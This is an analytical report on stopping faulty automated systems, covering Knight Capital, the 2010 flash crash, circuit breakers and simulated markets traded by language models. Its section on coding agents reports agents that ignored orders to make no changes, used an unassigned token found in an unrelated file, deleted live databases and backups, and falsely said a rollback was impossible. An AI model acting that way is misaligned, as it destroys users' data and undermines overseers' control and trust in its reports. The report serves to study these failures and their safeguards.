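The window has four parts: noticing that something is wrong (say 20 minutes), diagnosing the cause (15), deciding to stop (5) and stopping (5). If the manager stops the fleet before looking for the cause, the window shrinks from 45 to 30 minutes and the fleet makes about 100 fewer errors. But 99% of the refunds this delays would have been right. Customers can wait an hour for a refund, but a hospital might be reluctant to switch off agents that schedule urgent scans.

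Noticing the fault can easily take the longest. If a clerk checks one refund in 1,000, the fleet will on average make about 1,000 wrong refunds before the clerk sees one, however fast it works. At seven errors a minute, that takes 2.4 hours. To catch the fault after about 100 errors, the retailer would have to check one refund in 100, or 10,000 a day.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, investigated and published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

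The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router. This left Power Peg with no way of stopping, and Knight did not retest it.

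In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight did not notice the mistake during the staged installation because the programme had not yet begun.

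From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept ordering shares that Knight had already obtained for its customers. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

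Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in one account, but they had trouble finding the cause because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources and the monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy. While technology staff looked for the fault, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg on them, so the flag now switched it on there too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when its output was abnormal, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

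When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that automatically block any order that would take the whole firm past a preset capital limit. Brokers must also have controls to block orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Knight had no firm-wide limit connected to its orders, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the monitoring tool did not display it.

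If the unwanted positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million within the first second and $100 million in about 40 seconds. At a hundredth of that pace, the account would still have passed $2 million in under 90 seconds. An enforced limit could have ended the incident before anyone understood it. Knight already shut down some of one trading group's strategies automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so it knew how to build such a control.

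Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed only the system involved, and the SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the first brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Coding agents that deleted live data

Knight's router was ordinary software that repeated one mistake millions of times. Since 2025, several people have described AI coding agents that did serious damage with a few commands.

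In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing an agent made by Replit, which sells AI tools for building software. He had told the agent to make no changes, but Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent said this took "seconds", and there is no other evidence of how long it took. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, and admits it had not realised that the test and live versions of the product shared a database.

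The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he recovered the data himself. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its recovery tools. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans.

A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, went further because it also deleted the backups. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatched credential during routine work on a test system. To fix it, the agent looked for an access token, a code that lets a program use an account, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live database with a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed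 in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

Crane told Railway publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not say whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup, so his customers had to handle Saturday's car collections without recent bookings. Railway later recovered the database, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

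Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or systems. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave the token access to the whole account. He also explains that Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

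On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while the owner was watching. He had let the agent use Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems using a file that lists what already exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. The owner, alexeyondata, recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he cancelled the run partway and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the file from his old computer, and it listed the live course platform. The agent loaded the file and ran a command to destroy everything on the list.

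The command also deleted every backup the owner could see, but Amazon's support staff found one he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps separate backups, tests every night that one of them works, and runs all such commands himself.

Two later cases are weaker evidence because each rests on one developer's Reddit post. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that gave a live database to a tool that wipes scratch copies, naming it as the scratch copy. All 22 tables were erased within about ten minutes. The project was personal, and the developer could recover most of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a post, since removed, about Claude Code deleting 48,218 files. The agent had treated links to folders as the folders themselves,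 according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, and the project's file history could not be recovered.

Companies do not always accept that an agent was to blame. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon calls the event brief and limited to one service in one region. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual command. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which helps whether the agent or the role was at fault.

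The deletions in these cases took from seconds to about ten minutes, whereas recovery took a day at DataTalks.Club and longer at PocketOS. The cases cannot show how often agents delete live data, because people report disasters and rarely report uneventful days. They also do not involve fleets of agents.

### What a stop switch has to do

A stop switch for a fleet must reach every copy. The retailer could send each copy an instruction to stop, but might miss copies that an engineer started separately. If the switch misses 1% of copies during a fault that causes errors in 1% of refunds, the 100 copies still running will make about 100 errors a day, as many as the staff can fix.

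Agents may also ignore instructions, as Lemkin found. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. The off switch is safer outside the copies, at a point every action must pass through. If the retailer's payment system rejects all requests from refund agents, it hardly matters how many copies are still running.

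For systems that the retailer does not control, such as a bank's, engineers can revoke the credentials the copies use. They need to know about every credential the agents can reach. The PocketOS agent, for example, used one that nobody had given it for the task. Tokens that expire automatically limit the damage if engineers overlook a credential. If each token lasts 15 minutes and engineers stop issuing new ones, even a whole fleet that ignored the switch would make only about 100 more errors. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's recommended connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's computer.

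The switch must also handle half-finished refunds. If each refund takes a copy one minute, about 700 are in progress at any moment. A copy that stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment leaves a refund that looks unpaid, and another copy may pay it again when the fleet restarts. The retailer could let every copy finish its current refund, but if the fault spoils 1% of refunds, this would cause about seven more errors. It could instead give each refund a number that the bank will accept only once, so that every copy can stop immediately without a customer being paid twice.

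At DataTalks.Club, the harm to the live system came from cleaning up what the cancelled run had left behind, not from the run itself. Knight had a similar problem on a larger scale, since it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after it stopped the router.

### When stopping helps

The speed of an error matters much less if people can easily reverse it, as they could if the bank let the retailer recall payments. Someone still has to notice the error before the chance to reverse it runs out and before others act on it. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but its customers had already spent a weekend reconstructing bookings by hand.

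Slow errors can do as much harm as fast ones. A fault that spoils one refund in 10,000 adds 100 errors a day, and over 33 days it does as much harm as the 1% fault does in eight hours. A stop switch wouldn't help until someone noticed the fault. In 2025, a fault at Anthropic misdirected requests for 30 days because people struggled to tell its effects from normal variation. More checking would shorten such a period far more than a faster switch would.

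A stop switch can't prevent a single instant deletion, because the harm is done before anyone can use it. Crane responded within ten minutes, but the command had already destroyed the data. Only safeguards set up beforehand could have helped, such as a token with fewer permissions or a backup stored elsewhere. Railway's new 48-hour delay postpones the irreversible step, which gives people time to notice and cancel it.

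Between these extremes, the retailer can estimate how long it has to stop a fault by dividing the number of errors it can tolerate by the number the fault causes each minute. If it can tolerate 100 errors, it has 14 minutes to stop a fault that makes 1% of refunds wrong, and a manager on duty might act in that time. It has only about nine seconds if every refund is wrong. Nobody can read an alert, decide what to do and act that fast, so the retailer needs a limit that stops the fleet automatically. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers for the same reason. A rate limit, which caps the number of actions per minute, would give the manager more time.

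Faster response is therefore worth paying for when errors add up one by one, people cannot easily undo them, and the time allowed is longer than staff need to react. When the time allowed is shorter, limits set in advance are the only protection, and they work only against harm that someone has anticipated. The retailer might halt the fleet whenever more than 100 refunds an hour go to accounts that customers have not used before. That would catch the errors caused by a new account-number format, though it would also halt the fleet after a format change that the agents handled correctly. A cap on total payments would miss the errors, because the agents would send the right amounts to the wrong accounts.

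## Feedback between automated traders and the 2010 flash crash

The refund fleet's errors add up at a steady rate until someone stops it, because one wrong refund does not cause another. Harm can grow much faster when agents react to something their own actions change, such as a price. If a falling price makes trading programs sell, and their selling lowers the price further, the programs form a feedback loop. The result can be bad even if no program makes an error. The best-studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

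### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose bad news lowers a price by one unit, and each unit of fall triggers selling that lowers the price by a further g units. The first unit leads to a fall of g, which leads to a fall of g², and so on. The total fall is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

If each fall in price triggers automated selling that causes another fall g times as large, an initial fall of 1 unit grows to 2 units in total when g is 0.5, to 10 when g is 0.9, and without limit once g reaches 1. A cascade of errors follows the same arithmetic, but the traders need no contact with one another because they all watch the same price. Small changes matter most when g is already high. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total fall from 2 units to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall from 10 to 20.

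The value of g is the number of contracts traders sell for each point the price falls, multiplied by the number of points each contract sold lowers the price. If a one-point fall leads traders to sell 500 contracts, and selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by one point, g is 0.5. If half the buyers then leave, so that selling 500 contracts is enough to lower the price by a point, g rises to 1 even though the sellers' behaviour has not changed.

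Similar rules raise g because more traders sell at the same moment. A small fall in price triggers only a few of a hundred funds if each has a different selling threshold, but it may trigger all of them if they share one.

Borrowed money raises g because a fall in prices can force borrowers to sell, while investors without loans can wait. Suppose an investor buys $500 of shares with $100 of their own money and a $400 loan, and the lender allows a loan of at most four times the investor's own money. If the shares lose 1%, they are worth $495 and the investor's own money has shrunk to $95. The lender now allows a loan of only $380, so the 1% fall forces the investor to sell $20 of shares, about 4% of the holding.

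Buyers looking for bargains lower g, and can make it negative. If each unit of fall attracts enough buying to raise the price by half a unit, g is −0.5 and a one-unit shock ends as a fall of two thirds of a unit. This is probably normal in a busy market, which is why most bad news doesn't cause a crash. Real prices don't fall without limit even when g is above 1, because sellers run out of things to sell or the price becomes low enough to attract new buyers.

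The formula gives the size of the fall, but its speed depends on how long each round takes. When g is 0.9, the price takes about 22 rounds to complete nine tenths of its fall. That gives people about three weeks to notice and buy if traders react once a day, but only about 22 seconds if programs react once a second.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Worries about European government debt had already made investors nervous that day. Until mid-afternoon, though, the fall in US markets was "significant, but not extraordinary", according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published these findings 12 days later. That September the two agencies released a fuller report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

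At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

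At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold contracts for long, bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Other traders bought E-minis while selling shares, or funds that track the index, to profit from the gap between the two prices. This passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

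Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded 140,000 contracts, a third of the total, many of them with one another. Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, quotes these figures from the regulators' report and calls the trading "hot potato volume". This trading could speed up the fund's selling because the fund's program set its pace by the volume of trading. If each contract the fund sold changed hands ten times in the next minute, those ten trades would lead the program to sell another 0.9 contracts the minute after, even if nobody new wanted to buy. The order was for a fixed 75,000 contracts, so this loop could not increase the total sold, but it could compress hours of selling into minutes.

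Meanwhile, by 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts since 2:32, and at that average pace it alone could have used up the remaining buy orders in about 25 seconds. If the effect of a sale on the price is inversely proportional to the number of waiting buy orders, a hundredfold drop in those orders raises g a hundredfold, so a harmless g of 0.01 in the morning would become 1 in the afternoon.

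At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange does this automatically when the latest trade would otherwise set off a run of stop-loss orders large enough to push the price outside a fixed range. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one investor's sale can trigger the next. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

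Shares went on falling. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out in testimony that month that the stock market had no equivalent pause. With few buyers for individual shares, stop-loss orders pushed prices lower still. Some shares traded for one cent, because the only bids left were placeholders that professional traders had posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

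The fund kept selling after prices began to recover. According to the preliminary findings, it finished at about 2:51, so it sold roughly 40,000 contracts in the five and a half minutes after the pause. This was nearly three times its average pace during the fall, yet prices rose. The same staff also note that this fund and others had made hedging sales of similar size before. A large sale may have started the crash, but a shortage of buyers was also needed.

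### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues obtained records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes that identified each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day but ended it holding almost no contracts. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. The team compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three ordinary days and during the crash.

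The high-frequency traders did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell on 6 May. As on ordinary days, they tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. But the link between the market makers' holdings and prices shifted, and some market makers did not trade at all that day.

High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, investors who wanted to sell and stay out sold about 34,000 more contracts than buy-and-hold investors bought. High-frequency traders and market makers could not have absorbed the difference without holding several times their usual amount. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped sharply.

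Kirilenko and colleagues also examined trading around price changes. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders did about 34% of the selling that accepted a waiting buyer's price. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped to a new level, then fell to 15% in the first 100 afterwards. They were unusually good at taking the last bids at the old price, which left slower sellers with the lower one. The pattern was similar during the crash.

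These findings suggest that the fast traders did not panic, but they may still have made the crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 version of their paper that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by getting their trades in ahead of others. The published version makes the narrower claim that their trading pattern stayed the same. Both can be true, because a pattern that costs other traders a fraction of a cent on a calm day can speed up a fall when there are hardly any buyers. An inspector watching these programs from 3 to 5 May would have seen the same behaviour that appeared on 6 May, and would have had no reason to stop them.

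### Disagreement about the cause

When the final report came out, Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit". Others thought the report put too much weight on the mutual fund. Themis Trading argued that the fund's order was not the problem, and that the high-frequency traders' frantic exchange of contracts had made the fund's program, which was limited to 9% of volume, finish in 20 minutes.

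Nanex, a firm that sells market data, went further and claimed that the fund never placed an order that would trade at once against a waiting buyer. If so, the fund only waited for others to buy, which makes it harder to see how it pushed the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen that contradicts this, finding that half of the fund's orders waited at a set price but the other half sold immediately at whatever price was available. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Another group of researchers found signs that trading had become dangerously one-sided hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile when the fund began to sell.

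In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his home in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. They alleged that his large sell orders in the E-mini had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea doesn't show how much his orders contributed to the crash. A spoofer's sell orders would make a crash more likely by frightening buyers away, which raises g, but the worries about Europe did the same. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao, the fund or the fast traders, so each one's share of the blame will probably stay uncertain.

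The dispute is mainly about what started the fall and who drove away the buyers. The account of the feedback largely holds either way, because stop-loss orders are designed to sell when prices fall, and the fund's program tied its selling to everyone else's trading. These programs all appear to have worked as intended, whereas Knight Capital's router two years later repeated one firm's mistake regardless of how other traders reacted.

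### Similar funds in August 2007

Feedback can also occur when trading is slower. In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models suffered unprecedented losses. According to press reports, one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one large investor had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded repayment. Funds with similar models owned similar shares, so the sale also lowered the value of their portfolios, and some of them had to sell too.

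Khandani and Lo (2011) later used data on individual transactions to date the selling more precisely, finding a brief unwinding between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening on 6 August until 1:00 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy also withdrew some of their money from the market. Funds had been selling and reducing their borrowing since July, so the process took weeks rather than minutes.

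The evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' trading records. They simulated the returns of typical strategies and looked for the pattern that a forced sale would leave. Their explanation fits the concentration of losses among similar funds, but they present it as a hypothesis. The episode is relevant here because the funds' managers had days to react and still could not avoid the losses. A manager who stops selling while competitors continue may just have to sell later at a worse price.

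### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker interrupts a feedback loop between rounds by automatically halting activity when a measured quantity passes a set limit. US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not quite large enough to trigger them. The current rules stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and close the market for the day at 20%. Futures on share indexes have limits at the same three levels, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

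After the flash crash, regulators added limits for individual shares, which can collapse while the index holds up. The current rules keep each share within a band around its recent price. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how a share enters a "limit state" if the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band or the highest bid rises to the top. If nobody takes or cancels that offer or bid within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A five-second pause gives only other programs time to respond, whereas five minutes lets people decide whether a price makes sense. CFTC and SEC staff gave this as a reason for single-share pauses in May 2010, writing that a pause should bring in both manual and automated buyers.

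A pause can fail if it covers only part of the market. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. The regulators' staff recorded that some people thought the slowdown had made the fall worse by sending sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the selling they are meant to stop. If investors expect trading to halt after a 7% fall, anyone who needs to sell will try to do so at 5% or 6%, and the rush pushes the price to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, a halt lowers g to zero, but the expectation of a halt raises g beforehand.

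China provides the most striking evidence for the magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Because the limits were only two points apart, investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt. But Chinese shares kept falling in the weeks after the suspension, so some of that selling would have happened anyway.

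The US experience looks better. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the 7% limit halted trading on four days, and the market didn't go on to reach the 13% limit on any of them. In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange proposed making the market-wide rules permanent (Federal Register, 2021). These four halts aren't enough to tell whether investors rushed to sell beforehand, because nobody knows how fast prices would have fallen without a limit. The contrast with China suggests that the design of the limits matters, particularly the distance between one limit and the next.

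The five-second pause of 2010 may have avoided the magnet effect. It depended on other investors' stop-loss orders, which traders could not see, so nobody could easily tell that it was about to start. CME Group, which designed the pause and so had an interest in showing that it worked, credits it with the recovery. Bargain hunters might have arrived at about that time anyway. Still, the E-mini stopped falling at the second the pause began, while shares without a pause kept falling.

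### When the precedent applies

The flash crash is a useful precedent for AI agents only where three conditions hold:

1. All the agents watch the same condition and respond to it in similar ways.
2. Their actions change that condition in the direction that triggers more of the same actions.
3. They respond faster than whatever normally brings the condition back, such as bargain hunters in a market.

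Traders built on language models could meet all three conditions if their decisions are similar enough. The refund fleet doesn't meet the second, because refunding one customer doesn't make the next refund more likely.

Hospital appointments could also meet all three conditions. Suppose a city publishes the waiting time for a skin specialist, and many patients use AI agents to manage their bookings. When the wait grows, each agent books early in case its user needs an appointment later, which lengthens the wait that the other agents see. If each extra day of waiting leads to enough early bookings to add another 0.8 days, a specialist's absence that would otherwise have added two days to the wait adds ten in total.

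The outcome then depends on how often the agents check the waiting time. If they check every hour, nine tenths of the increase arrives within about ten hours, but the hospital may need a week to arrange extra clinics. If they check once a month, the extra clinics will have opened before the second round of bookings. Slowing the agents would therefore help, and so would requiring a doctor's referral for each appointment. An agent could then no longer book one just in case, so the second condition would not hold however often the agents checked.

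## Markets traded by language models

Trading programs can drive a price down together only if they respond to it in similar ways. Nobody has observed a real market in which language models do much of the trading, so the evidence on whether they would behave alike comes from simulations. Three recent ones seem to contradict each other. In one, models from different companies traded more alike the more capable they were. In another, copies of the same model disagreed. In the third, similarity between models had little effect on market-wide selling.

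### Better models, more similar trades

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. The situations varied in the share's fair value, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. One of the researchers, Andrew Lo, had previously studied the hedge-fund losses of August 2007.

If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, two models that both buy it are both right. To remove this kind of agreement, Ross and colleagues averaged each model's order over five attempts, estimated how strongly its orders followed the gap between price and value, and kept only the part that the gap did not explain. They then measured how closely these remainders moved together for each pair of models across the 64 situations.

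Two models' remainders were more similar when the models scored higher on general tests unrelated to finance. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Because the remainders had a correlation of about 0.48, the variance formula for correlated errors implies that averaging over any number of models would not bring this below 0.010. The average of even a very large crowd of these models would vary about as much as the average of two independent traders.

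The seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. If the weakest model ordered almost at random, its remainders would match no other model's. All six of its pairs would then combine low ability with low similarity, and a trend would appear even if the other six models were all equally alike. Significance tests that treat the 21 pairs as separate observations therefore overstate the certainty. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions that a trading firm might not choose.

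A remainder includes the model's reaction to price trends and analysts' opinions, which may be sensible, so it is not necessarily an error either. As with the research on models' wrong answers, how alike the models seem depends on what the researcher subtracts first.

### Accurate and misleading information

Ross and colleagues next built a simulated market for one share, with language models trading alongside programs that bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the rounds, and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each run used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

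The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all the traders were language models, the average gap was about $1.33 with Gemini, which traded the most aggressively when the price was wrong, and $2.10 with Sonnet, which was the most cautious. These agents worked against a feedback loop because they bought when the price was below the true value.

In another version, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. The price now strayed further from fair value the more language models there were. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed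 and vague.

The researchers ran each condition five times with accurate information and three times with misleading comments, so the exact multiples are uncertain. The artificial setting is a bigger limitation, because the comments told the agents what to do and no trader had another source of information. In a real market, investors who knew the true value could have profited by buying the underpriced share. The experiment shows how badly prices can go wrong when every informed trader accepts the same false story, which is close to a worst case.

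### A run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a different decision, whether to take money out of a fund before others do. Fifty investors each own one share, and 30 of them can withdraw. Each investor who withdraws receives 1, but the fund has to sell investments worth 1.25 to pay them, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

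If the fund's investments will return 1.2, an investor does better by staying than by withdrawing, as long as the other 29 also stay. If they withdraw, an investor who stays receives only about 0.79. Everyone should withdraw if the return is below 1, and everyone should stay if it is above about 1.5. Between those values, a full run and no run are both reasonable, depending on what each investor expects the others to do.

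The researchers first gave the 30 decisions to Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error. Each agent estimates the payoffs from staying and withdrawing and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. After 500,000 practice rounds, all the agents withdrew when the return was below about 1.12 and stayed when it was higher.

The researchers then made the fund risky without changing its average return. For example, instead of a certain 1.6, it had an 80% chance of paying 2 and a 20% chance of paying nothing. All the agents now withdrew from funds this strong, although staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

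The cause is the way the agents learn. After each round, an agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. If the estimate starts at 1.6, five failures in a row bring it down to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance that any given five rounds all fail is only about one in 3,000, but such a streak is almost certain to occur in long training. The agent then withdraws, and it can see the fund succeed only when it happens to experiment, which it does less and less often. Each agent that withdraws also lowers the payoff for those that stay. When a failed fund returned 0.75 instead of nothing, the agents no longer withdrew from funds in which staying was clearly better.

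Language models behaved differently. Thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, each deciding separately, were almost unaffected by the added risk because they compared average payoffs. But when the right choice depended on what the others did, the copies split, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to its minimum. In their written reasoning, some copies assumed the others would stay because that was best for everyone, some assumed they would not, and some gave both outcomes even odds.

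When each of the 30 copies instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, all of them reasoned that investors would withdraw if their estimate fell below some threshold. In one round, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. Even with this common rule, some investors could still abandon a sound fund.

The test covered only one language model, which made each decision once. Real investors can watch a run develop over hours or days, and copies of a model that at first split between staying and withdrawing might all withdraw once they saw others leaving.

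### Speculators that learn to hold back

Agents that learn by trial and error can also act together to their own benefit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learned this way. The speculators came to earn more than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement or communication.

Suppose two speculators know that a $100 share is worth $120. If both buy heavily, the price jumps and neither earns much. If both buy a little at a time, the price stays low for longer and both earn more, at the expense of investors who sell too cheaply. Programs could learn this restraint from their own profits, without exchanging any messages for an inspector to find.

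*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of the fund experiment, contrasts this "win-win" for the speculators with the "lose-lose" outcome of the experiment's Q-learning agents. Both results come from simple learning programs, so neither shows that language models would collude.

### Household portfolios and automatic selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI advisers that manage many households' savings. The advisers trade the shares of 20 large US companies, with price movements drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each adviser gets its opinions about shares from one of a few model providers. Many also follow automatic rules. Half sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

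In Kohli's main scenario, one provider serves about 80% of clients, which was the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. However many clients there are, their advisers' opinions are about as varied as those of two independent investors. Even with a huge number of equally popular providers, they would be only as varied as those of 3.5 independent investors. Kohli took the similarity between different providers' models from Ross and colleagues, so his results are not separate evidence of it.

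Kohli then measured the five-day price falls that the advisers themselves caused. If the advisers managed 1% of the market, these falls exceeded 0.6% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.4% if they managed 5% of the market and 2.2% if they managed 15%. He also simulated an older kind of automatic adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. It caused falls only about half to two thirds as large.

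Having one dominant provider did not make the falls worse. The advisers' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the automatic rules sold shares of every company at once. But similar opinions led clients to crowd into the same individual shares.

Similarity mattered more when a provider's model made a mistake. Kohli gave one provider's model a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, but 0.19% if it served 10%. When every provider's model received the same false view, the market fell about 1.2% however clients were divided among providers. This limits his main result, because similar opinions are harmless to the market as a whole only while they concern which shares to prefer. If the models all turned pessimistic about shares in general, the advisers would sell together even without an automatic rule.

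The remedies that worked changed how the advisers sold, not which model they used:

| Remedy | Change in the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | None |
| More personalised opinions | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to opinions, strongest version | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the advisers' trading once it passes 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
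| Giving clients' selling rules different settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three remedies together | 63% smaller |

The three remedies together had no measurable cost to clients. The strongest noise cost clients about 2.3% a year, because the advisers traded far more often. The cap took effect on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when Kohli combined it with the other two remedies.

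Giving advisers different settings worked better than slowing their sales for rules that sell when volatility rises, because every adviser sees the same volatility however slowly it trades. Slower selling worked better for rules that sell after a loss, because it reduced the further losses that would have triggered more sales.

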